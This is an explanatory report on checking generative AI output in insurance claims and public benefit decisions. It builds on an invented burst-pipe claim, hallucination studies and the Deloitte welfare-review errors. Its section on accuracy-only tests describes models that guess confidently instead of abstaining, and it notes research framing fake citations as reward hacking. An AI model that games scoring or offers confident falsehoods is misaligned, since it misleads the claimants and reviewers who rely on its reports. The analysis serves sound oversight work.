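# Human review of generative AI output in insurance claims and other consequential decisions

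## What generative AI does in a claim file, and who decides

Insurers and public agencies decide whether to pay claims using evidence from files of forms, reports, photographs and letters. Many organisations now use generative models to process these files. The models produce new text, such as summaries, extracts, letters and answers to questions, whereas older systems mostly produced a score or a label. The text reads smoothly whether or not it is right, and sometimes it contains a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the file does not support. The usual safeguard is human review, in which someone who knows claims checks the text before the organisation acts on it.

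Much of the concern is about consequential decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as refusing a claim or ending a benefit. An adverse decision denies, reduces, delays or ends what the person asked for.

### One claim, from notice to appeal

In an invented claim on a homeowner's policy, a pipe bursts on 14 January. The policy covers sudden escape of water and excludes gradual leakage. The repair estimate is $18,400, and the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, is $1,000. If the policy covers the loss and the estimate stands, the insurer owes $17,400; if the exclusion applies, it owes nothing. The 62-page claim file includes a note in which the plumber writes that the joint had corroded but failed suddenly.

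A claim opens with the notice of loss, when the policyholder phones, fills in a form or types into a chat window. The insurer records what happened and assigns an adjuster, who investigates the loss and puts a value on it. Insurers already use generative models at this stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's digest of a European survey, lists chatbots that give information on claims and systems that summarise customer calls among the uses in production. If a chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that the policy excludes burst pipes, the policyholder may never file a claim, which leaves no file for anyone to review.

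The adjuster next investigates the claim, collecting the photographs, the estimate, the plumber's note and the policy wording, and a model can extract facts from them into fixed fields. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes a prototype that does this for injury claims. The prototype processes each document separately, then combines the results into one record for the claim. It fills qualitative fields such as injury severity from a closed list that includes "unknown" for cases where the documents don't settle the matter, and it gives each value a rationale that cites the source document. Two clinicians reviewed the extractions and scored them at 4 out of 5 or better in every category of variable. However, language models had written the test files from simulated patient records,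 and real files are probably messier. Lieberthal and colleagues also concede that their controls cannot fully prevent an extraction that is coherent but wrong. This could happen in the pipe claim if the field for cause offered only "sudden" and "gradual", because neither accurately describes a joint that corroded slowly and gave way at once.

The model can also condense the whole file into a page for the adjuster. According to the summary in the invented claim, the plumber found "long-term corrosion and leakage". He found corrosion but didn't report leakage, and the summary omits the word "suddenly", on which cover depends. An adjuster who relies on the summary would think the loss fits the exclusion, although the plumber's note describes a loss that the policy probably covers. This is a material error, meaning one that could change the decision, the amount paid or the reasons given.

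Someone then makes the coverage decision by comparing the facts with the policy's terms. The insurer either pays the claim, less the deductible, or sends a denial letter with reasons. A generative model can draft that letter too. If it works from the faulty summary, the letter will give leakage as the reason for denial. A later reader could easily take the agreement between the two documents for corroboration, though both rest on the same mistake.

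A policyholder who disagrees with a decision can ask the insurer to reconsider, complain to the regulator or go to court. Health insurance has a more formal route, which *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes as an appeal inside the plan followed by an external review by an independent body. Health plans also make many decisions before the claim stage, through prior authorisation, when they decide whether to cover a treatment the patient has not yet had. An error at that point can delay the treatment itself. KFF reports that patients also use generative models to write appeal letters from their medical records and plan documents, and that clinicians use them to write up visits and prepare authorisation requests. An insurer's model may therefore be summarising text that another model generated, and a mistake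 could have entered the file before the insurer received it.

Decisions about public benefits follow much the same steps, with an application instead of a notice of loss and an eligibility rule instead of an insurance policy.

### Predictive, generative and agentic systems

A claims department may run several kinds of AI on the same file, and the differences matter for review. At a meeting in August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates the financial strength of insurers, offered US state regulators a set of working definitions, which appear in the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). (NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the state regulators coordinate.)

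Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags. On the pipe claim, it might estimate the likelihood of fraud or send the claim to a fast track. Its output is a number or a category, which the insurer can often compare later with what happened. Generative AI creates content, such as the summary of the 62 pages. A summary has no single number to compare with an outcome, and any sentence in it may be wrong even if the others are right. Agentic AI works through a series of steps towards a goal and can use tools, update records or move a claim forward. On the pipe claim, it could summarise the file, apply the exclusion, send the denial and close the claim. Imsirovic worried that one error in such a system could set off others before a person could step in.

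Imsirovic warned against treating this as a ranking of danger. He argued that how much oversight a system needs depends on how important the decision is, how much the system can do alone, whether the insurer can explain the result, how quickly the system can change, and how far the insurer depends on an outside supplier. An agent that processes narrowly defined policy amendments may need less governance than one of the same type that pays claims. He put claim summaries for adjusters somewhere in the middle. A person still makes the decision, but the summary matters enough that the person needs the information, time and authority to question it.

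Imsirovic said that agentic systems at insurers remain mostly in early pilots, and that those he sees in use tend to do low-stakes work such as answering frequent questions. The trend is clearer outside insurance. He cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute with the Bank of England, which examined more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents. The number of servers able to execute payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures count what developers have made available and don't show that any insurer lets an agent pay a claim.

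### Approving each output, or watching many

The kind of AI system does not determine who decides. State regulators are drafting the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire for insurers that twelve states have been piloting. The NAIC's September 2026 draft distinguishes three roles for a system. In a "support" role, the system provides information without suggesting a decision. In an "augmentation" role, it suggests an answer or advises the person who decides. In an "automation" role, no human intervenes.

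Under these definitions, a file summary seems to count as support, since it recommends nothing. But a summary that describes the loss in nearly the words of an exclusion, as in the pipe claim, comes close to recommending denial. The classification also matters because the draft treats only models that augment or automate decisions as having direct consumer impact. An insurer could therefore list its summariser among its AI systems but leave it out of the column where a regulator would look first. Regulators have recognised part of this problem. When a life insurers' trade association suggested excluding algorithms that make no autonomous decisions, the working group refused, saying that such systems still influence decisions, according to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting that NAIC (2026) released.

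Where a person does decide, there are two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each output before it takes effect. For example, the adjuster opens the summary of the pipe claim, checks it, and approves or corrects it. With monitoring, a person oversees many outputs by watching error reports or reading a sample, and steps in when something looks wrong, so most outputs take effect without anyone having read them for errors.

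If an insurer's model produced 10,000 summaries a month and 5% of them contained a material error, 500 summaries a month could change a decision, a payment or the reasons for it. Both figures are invented to illustrate the scale. Some of the errors would favour the policyholder and others, like the one in the pipe claim, would favour the insurer.

If a person must approve every summary, each minute of checking per summary adds up to about 167 hours a month, roughly the working time of one full-time employee. Checking a summary against a 62-page file takes more than a minute, so requiring approval of every summary creates pressure to skim. Monitoring takes much less time but misses many more errors. Someone who reads a random sample of 200 summaries will find about 10 of the 500 errors, even with perfect attention, and the other 490 will reach the people who use the summaries. A sample of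 that size can still show that something is wrong with the system, but it does almost nothing for a policyholder whose summary wasn't in it.

### What the adoption surveys count

The most detailed American figures on insurers' use of AI come from four NAIC surveys, one for each major line of business. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) presents them together. The percentages in the table cover companies that were using AI, planning to use it or exploring its use.

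| Line of business | Survey year | Companies | Using, planning or exploring AI | The same, in claims work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | no comparable figure |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | 54% |

The surveys counted AI and machine learning of all kinds, from image recognition to fraud scoring, so none of these figures is for generative AI alone. The car survey also predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The figures are not strictly comparable across lines of insurance, because the life and health surveys included generalised linear models, a family of statistical formulas that insurers have long used in pricing, and the car and home surveys did not.

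Sources also disagree on the health figure. The regulators' own memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), counts 86 of the 93 companies, or 92%, where Cole and colleagues count 78, or 84%. The memorandum also reports 7 companies with no plans to use AI, which accounts for all 93. The 84% figure is more widely cited, but KFF and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) both give it as the share of insurers that use AI, omitting that it includes companies only planning or exploring its use.

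The home insurance survey is the closest match to the pipe claim. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reports that 44 companies were using models to triage claims, 44 to spot chances of recovering the cost from whoever caused the loss, and 36 to evaluate images of damage. Only 2 used them to determine the settlement amount, and a couple were researching uses in approving or denying claims. Car insurers had gone further, with 50 using models to determine settlements. Nearly all of these uses are predictive. The closest thing to a file summary in Gaffney's account of home claims is a document classifier mentioned in the write-in comments.

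Among health insurers selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, but only 12% to deny them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. In Humphreys's table, the counts are 52 and 9 companies. The gap is somewhat reassuring about machines issuing denials, but less so about people issuing denials after reading a model's summary, since those denials would count as human ones.

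The best recent survey of generative AI in insurance comes from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which questioned 347 insurers in 25 countries. EIOPA (2026) reported in February that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tools made up 64% of the reported uses, including tools that extract data from invoices, recordings and medical reports and tools that generate emails. The insurers named hallucination as the leading risk. DLA Piper notes that 84 of the 957 uses in the survey were agentic. American regulators may soon have similar figures, because the draft supplement asks insurers to count generative and agentic models separately from other kinds. NAIC hopes to adopt the supplement in November 2026.

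European and American insurers say much the same thing about who decides, namely that they keep a human in the loop. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) describes this as a core principle for the European companies. It is also the answer Imsirovic hears most consistently when he asks American insurers how they govern AI, including the tools that summarise claims for adjusters. When a commissioner asked him whether written procedures were beginning to appear, he replied that most of what he hears comes in conversation and that he has not seen much documentation.

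## Grading errors from partly true to false

A reviewer who has to approve or correct a summary needs to know what counts as an error and which errors matter. Labeling each sentence "true" or "hallucinated" doesn't help much with the pipe claim. The faulty summary is mostly right, and even its worst sentence is half right, because the plumber did find corrosion.

### Five kinds of error

The table sorts errors by how much of the statement is true, starting with the truest. All the examples come from the pipe claim.

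| Kind of error | Example | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but incomplete | "The plumber found that the joint had corroded." | The plumber added that the joint failed suddenly. |
| Correct fact, wrong emphasis or inference | "The joint had corroded, so the loss was gradual." | The corrosion was slow, but the failure was sudden. |
| Real source that does not support the statement | "The plumber's note reports leakage." | The note exists and doesn't mention leakage. |
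| Wrong date, amount or person | "The repair estimate is $14,800." | The estimate is $18,400. |
| Wholly invented fact or clause | "The policy excludes any loss involving a corroded pipe." | The policy has no such clause. |

The top three rows are partly true statements, meaning that each contains a correct element but is wrong or misleading as a whole.

An error's place in this order has little to do with the harm it could cause. An insurer that relied on the swapped digits in the estimate would underpay by $3,600, while one that relied on the incomplete sentence about corrosion could refuse the whole $17,400. An invented name for the plumber's firm would probably change nothing. A grader therefore has to record severity separately from the kind of error, which still helps whoever maintains the system find the fault. Lieberthal and colleagues recommend that a working version of their extraction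 system distinguish between missing information, misreadings and true hallucinations.

Wrong details can make up most of the errors in some kinds of text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which studied summaries of stroke procedures, reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for four models. About three-quarters of those hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body or the wrong blood vessel. Some of the models were small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to newer ones. The pattern seems more likely to hold, because claim files also contain many similar names, dates and amounts that a model can mix up.

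### Why partly true statements are harder to notice

A partly true statement can be harder to catch than an invented exclusion clause, which a reader can expose by looking for it in the policy. A reader who opens the plumber's note to verify "long-term corrosion and leakage" will find the corrosion and may stop there. To catch the error, the reader has to read the whole note, see that it doesn't mention leakage, notice the word "suddenly", and know that cover depends on it.

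Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, made a similar argument about AI tools for legal research. They graded each answer for correctness, then graded the correct answers on their citations. A correct answer was "grounded" if its citations supported its main points, "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support them, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They counted an ungrounded answer only as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

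In one example, the researchers asked the tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten", who never existed. The tool cited a case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the link did lead to a real case. A reviewer who checked only that the case existed would have passed the answer.

Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the user has to open the source, read it, judge its authority and compare it with the statement. They did not measure this, as their experiment counted errors in the tools' answers, not how many of those errors lawyers missed. But inventions are easy to catch mainly when they come with a citation. An invented fact without one can be the slowest error of all to disprove, because the reader must go through all 62 pages to be sure it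 isn't there.

This scheme needs two changes for claims work. Magesh and colleagues marked a true answer as correct even if it did not fully address the question. Under that rule "the joint had corroded" would pass, so a claims grader also has to count omissions. They also graded answers against the law as it stands, whereas a claims grader has to compare a summary with the file. If the plumber was wrong about the joint, a faithful summary will repeat his mistake, and the adjuster has to find it during the investigation.

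### Grading a summary claim by claim

The grader first splits the summary into atomic claims, each the smallest statement that can be marked true or false on its own. The grader marks each claim as supported by the file, contradicted by it or absent from it, and notes the page. The grader then reads the file for facts that bear on the decision and lists any that the summary omits. Finally, the grader rates each error as material or not by replacing it with the correct version and seeing what would change.

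Suppose that the summary of the pipe claim reads as follows:

> The claim is on a homeowner's policy. A pipe burst on 14 January, and the policyholder reported the loss and sent photographs and a repair estimate of $18,400. A plumber examined the joint and found long-term corrosion and leakage. The policy covers sudden escape of water but excludes gradual leakage. If it covers this loss, the insurer owes $17,400 after the $1,000 deductible. The 62-page file also contains the policy wording and the plumber's note. An adjuster is investigating, and the insurer has not yet decided the claim.

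These eight sentences contain 20 atomic claims. The first sentence makes two claims, that the policy is a homeowner's policy and that the deductible is $1,000. The sentence about the plumber makes three, that he examined the joint, found long-term corrosion, and found leakage. The file supports 19 of the claims. The exception is the leakage, which does not appear in the file. The file does not strictly contradict it, because a joint could leak for months and then fail suddenly.

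The summary scores 95% because 19 of its 20 claims are correct. But correcting the one unsupported claim could turn a refusal into a payment of $17,400, so the error is material, and the correct claims do not offset it.

The omission is arguably worse, because the score doesn't count it. If someone deleted the words "and leakage", the summary would score 19 out of 19. It would still place a corroded joint next to an exclusion for gradual leakage without mentioning that the joint failed suddenly, so a reader could reach the same wrong decision.

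The score also depends on the unit of counting. The same text is 95% accurate by atomic claim and 87.5% accurate by sentence, and it fails if the test is whether a summary is free of material errors. Even the atomic count requires judgement. The plumber didn't write how long the joint had been corroding, so a stricter grader might count "long-term" as a separate claim and mark it absent, which would lower the score to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. These percentages are useful for comparing two versions of a system, provided that the same people split the text in the same way. The number of material errors is a better guide to whether an adjuster can rely on a particular summary.

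Severity ratings raise a similar problem. About 60% of the disagreements between the two clinicians in the study by Lieberthal and colleagues were between neighbouring categories, such as moderate and major injury. People who grade errors on a long scale will probably have the same trouble. Asking only whether an error could change the outcome leaves one dividing line to disagree about, though the answer still depends on the policy. Writing 4 January instead of 14 January would be harmless in most claims, but it would matter a great deal if the cover had started on 10 January.

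### What measured error rates imply for a long summary

Some of the most careful counts of these errors come from medicine. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. In each, a model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, producing 450 notes and 12,999 sentences in total. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and marked unsupported ones as hallucinations. They also searched the transcripts for clinically relevant sentences that the notes had left out, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or the patient's care. This is close to the test for a material error in an insurance claim.

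| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | about 19 | about 64 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A reviewer who checked only the sentences in the output, however carefully, would have missed about three-quarters of the major errors. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and the rest were errors of negation, context or causality. Inferring a gradual loss from a corroded joint would fit the causality category.

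The 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence, so a 40-sentence summary would contain 0.59 hallucinated sentences on average. If every sentence had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination would be 1 − 0.9853⁴⁰, or about 45%. For major hallucinations alone, at 84 in 12,999 sentences, the same calculation gives about 23%.

These percentages may be too high, because errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads the plumber's note may repeat the mistake in its sentences on the cause of the loss, coverage and the next step. Among 1,000 summaries of 40 sentences each, about 588 sentences would be hallucinated. They would affect about 447 summaries if they occurred independently, but only 196 if they occurred in groups of three. Reviewers would then see fewer bad summaries, with more errors in each, and the repetition could make a mistake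 look better supported than it is.

Errors also clustered in particular experiments. With one prompt, Asgari and colleagues found 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. When the model first extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them, they found 54, which is 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. On this evidence, splitting a text into small facts seems to work better for grading notes than for writing them. A revised prompt did much better, with one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore doesn't reliably predict how any single system will perform. Even with the revised prompt, major omissions could affect up to 40% of the notes, so the 5% assumed for the invented monthly caseload looks optimistic, although 25 medical notes are weak evidence about claim files.

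Other studies have found much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%, with the figure from Asgari and colleagues at the bottom. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which assessed possible harm to patients. Without severity ratings, these rates don't help much in deciding how closely to check.

The error rates reported for legal tools are much higher than the medical figures, partly because they are counted per answer rather than per sentence. An answer of 20 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of error, would contain at least one hallucination about a quarter of the time. Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three legal tools and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, compared with 42% for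 Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. These rates are also out of date, since they describe products from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers had finished testing the first.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte submitted its final report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had commissioned an independent review of the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The report contained nearly every kind of error in the table. On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of references that an academic had questioned.

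The list appears in emails that DEWR later released. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also appears not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real but had the wrong title. Deloitte used it to justify design principles for the system, but according to the journalist, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

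A second enquiry, in another set of DEWR documents, concerned a court case about a welfare debt. Deloitte had quoted the judge as saying that a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. The court's orders don't contain those words or the paragraphs 25 and 26 that the report cited. Another quotation was real but had the wrong paragraph number, and the case citation belonged to an unrelated migration case.

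Deloitte had used generative AI for what it regarded as publishing tasks. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, the firm said staff had asked AI tools to shorten an existing summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. It said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

DEWR's files also include a spreadsheet that marks each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required". This resembles grading by atomic claim, but without a severity rating, so a misspelt author's name gets the same mark as a book that doesn't exist. The check deals mainly with whether each source exists and has the right details, so a real source could pass without supporting the sentence that cites it. The marking was also inconsistent. The spreadsheet twice flags an ombudsman's report for having the wrong number, but elsewhere accepts the same wrong number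 as accurate.

On 26 September Deloitte sent DEWR corrected versions with new references and a revised summary of the court case. The firm said the changes did not affect its findings and recommendations, and Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) repeats this. It may be true, because much of the review concerned the system's code, and a false footnote doesn't change what the code does. But Deloitte's letter doesn't show that it is true, which would require tracing which findings, if any, relied on each faulty reference. DEWR had already warned the firm that the errors risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. This defence would be even weaker for errors in a denial letter, because the policyholder is entitled to dispute the stated reasons as well as the result.

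The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. In an apology to the department that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier account that a review had missed some errors. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, at first described the September changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. On 3 February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again to make further corrections, five months after Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that its full review was complete.

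## Why models produce false and partly true statements

The summary of the pipe claim mentions leakage that the plumber never reported. A model can produce such a sentence because it lacks a fact and supplies a likely one, or because it mishandles a document that it has in full. Researchers have developed a mathematical theory of how missing facts lead to errors. Mishandled documents matter more in claims work, and the evidence on them consists mostly of error counts.

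### Next-word training

A language model writes one word at a time (or one token, which may be a fragment of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far, picks one and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use a huge body of text and adjust the model to give more probability to the words that came next. A word the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the training loss, the error score that training reduces, while a word it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6.

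This loss measures how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is true. Writing about water damage often mentions corrosion and leakage together, so "and leakage" is a likely continuation of "long-term corrosion" whatever this plumber wrote. Putting the file in the prompt changes the probabilities, usually by a lot, but may not reduce the probability of an unsupported continuation to zero. If "and leakage" still had a 5% chance at that point (an invented figure), about one run in 20 would include it. The insurer could then get a correct summary and a wrong one from the same file.

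After pretraining, developers post-train a model to follow instructions and, among other things, to avoid falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why pretraining produces errors and why some remain after post-training. Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), online on 22 April 2026 and in print on 28 May. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

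### Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if all its training text were true, so mistakes in that text can't be the only cause of false statements.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all the plausible texts a model could produce into valid texts and errors. For hallucinations, an error is any text with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The paper then describes a hypothetical test in which the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half the items are training texts, which are all valid, and the other half are errors picked at random.

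Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if its own probability of producing that text is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem connects its mistakes on the test with its mistakes in writing:

> error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the chance that a generated text is an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly. V is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own texts fall above the 1/E cutoff and how often the training texts do.

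The proof deals separately with two kinds of mistake on the test. The first is labeling an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, and the model accepts it only if it would generate it with a probability above the cutoff of 1/E. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second is rejecting a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model produces texts below the cutoff about as often as they occur in the training data. At most V of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E of the model's total output. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be errors.

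For questions and answers, the theorem replaces V/E with the largest number of valid replies to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about 0.5%. If a model mislabelled 10% of the test items, its error rate would be at least 19.5% with perfect calibration (δ = 0). If δ were 10 percentage points, that minimum would fall to 9.5%.

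The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and predict text poorly. Post-training can increase δ, so the bound applies to base models, which have had only pretraining.

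By this argument, models should also make more errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, than on spelling, which follows patterns they can learn. In insurance, the standard wording of a common exclusion recurs in many policies, but a special term written for one policyholder may appear nowhere else. A model that answers from memory will probably do much better on the standard wording.

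### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The argument is about facts that the model has never seen, not the facts that appear once in its training data. It uses Alan Turing's estimate, in which the share of observations that occur once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training data mention birthdays 100 times, with 80 mentions of one celebrity's birthday and one mention each of 20 other people's. The once-only share is 20%, so the next birthday to come up has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to someone who isn't in the data. The model could know all 21 birthdays and still have no information about that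 person's. A calibrated model nevertheless gives a date about as often as people do in the training text, and nearly all of its dates for people who aren't in the data will be wrong.

No training method can avoid this, because a trained model cannot depend on answers that were missing from its data. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) therefore treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training.

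The 20% is an approximation for large amounts of data. For N training examples, the full bound subtracts 2/364, δ and a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the once-only share, and holds with 99% probability. With a once-only share of 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

The result does not explain invented references to books and articles well. Publications tend to be mentioned more than once in training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them, and Deloitte's report cited two books that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

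### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

Post-training ought to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstention, and on the tenth it could score lower than an answer containing hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data and designs, so a preference for guessing can carry over into the products.

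The table compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column adds a score that deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out ahead, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

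The alternative they recommend gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this expected score is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.75 makes the penalty 3, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the first penalty as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering under the first threshold and lose 1 point under the second, so it should answer under the first and abstain under the second.

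Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. In the 2025 version, they call it impractical to match the penalty to real harm because the harm depends on the use. An insurer testing one tool for one purpose is better placed to do this than someone designing a general test. If a wrong statement about cover did as much harm as 19 correct ones did good, the penalty for a wrong answer would be 19 times the credit for a correct one, and the confidence threshold for answering would be 0.95.

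A February 2026 experiment also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule stated in the questions, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

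This shows how a choice of score can discourage a useful safeguard, but not how much of the hallucination in existing models comes from past scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes but don't separate them empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some more direct evidence from training experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced incorrect answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, which are very different from claim files.

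### Errors made with the file in front of the model

The plumber's note is in the prompt, so whether it appeared in the training data hardly matters. The argument about incentives applies better here. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model searching for documents still gains from guessing when the search finds nothing useful. But their theory explains little about partly true statements. It treats a summary with one wrong word and a wholly invented one as the same kind of error, and it counts an accurate summary that omits "suddenly" as valid.

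Six other causes could produce errors in the pipe claim. The last column uses the kinds of error from the earlier scale.

| Cause | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed passage | The summary leaves out "suddenly", which appears once in 62 pages. | Correct but incomplete |
| Learned pattern overrides the file | Corroded joints often leak slowly, so the summary calls the loss gradual. | Correct fact, wrong inference |
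| Faulty retrieval | A search tool supplies an exclusion from another edition of the policy. | Real source that does not support the statement |
| Merged details | The date of the plumber's visit becomes the date of the loss. | Wrong date, amount or person |
| Gap filled with what is typical | The summary reports that the policyholder shut off the water, which the file doesn't mention. | Wholly invented fact |
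| Leading prompt | An adjuster asks why the leakage exclusion applies, and the model supplies reasons. | Correct fact, wrong inference |

The same error can have different causes. "Long-term corrosion and leakage" could come from a missed word, a learned pattern or a leading prompt, and nobody can tell which from the phrase alone. Finding out would require changing one thing at a time, for example by moving the plumber's note to the front of the file and running the summary again. Most of the experiments below show that a kind of error happens but don't isolate its cause in this way.

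Omissions are the best documented type of error, since they far outnumbered hallucinations in the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked. It isn't clear from the counts whether the model missed the omitted sentences or gave them too little weight. Splitting a long claim file into shorter parts might help with missed passages, but it wouldn't help if the model treats "suddenly" as unimportant.

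The evidence on learned patterns is less direct. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) lists conflicts in the data and failures of grounding among the influences on hallucination. The test it uses, TruthfulQA, checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, but doesn't give them a document that contradicts the misconception. Kalai and colleagues ran a small experiment that put the evidence in the prompt. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute the errors to the way models divide words into tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The cause is different from a learned pattern, but the result shows that a model can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the evidence it needs.

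The closest parallel to faulty retrieval in a system that searches policies comes from the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. These tools look up legal sources before answering, yet one still cited a real case for a statement that the case didn't support. A claims tool that retrieved last year's policy wording could make the same mistake while linking to a genuine policy.

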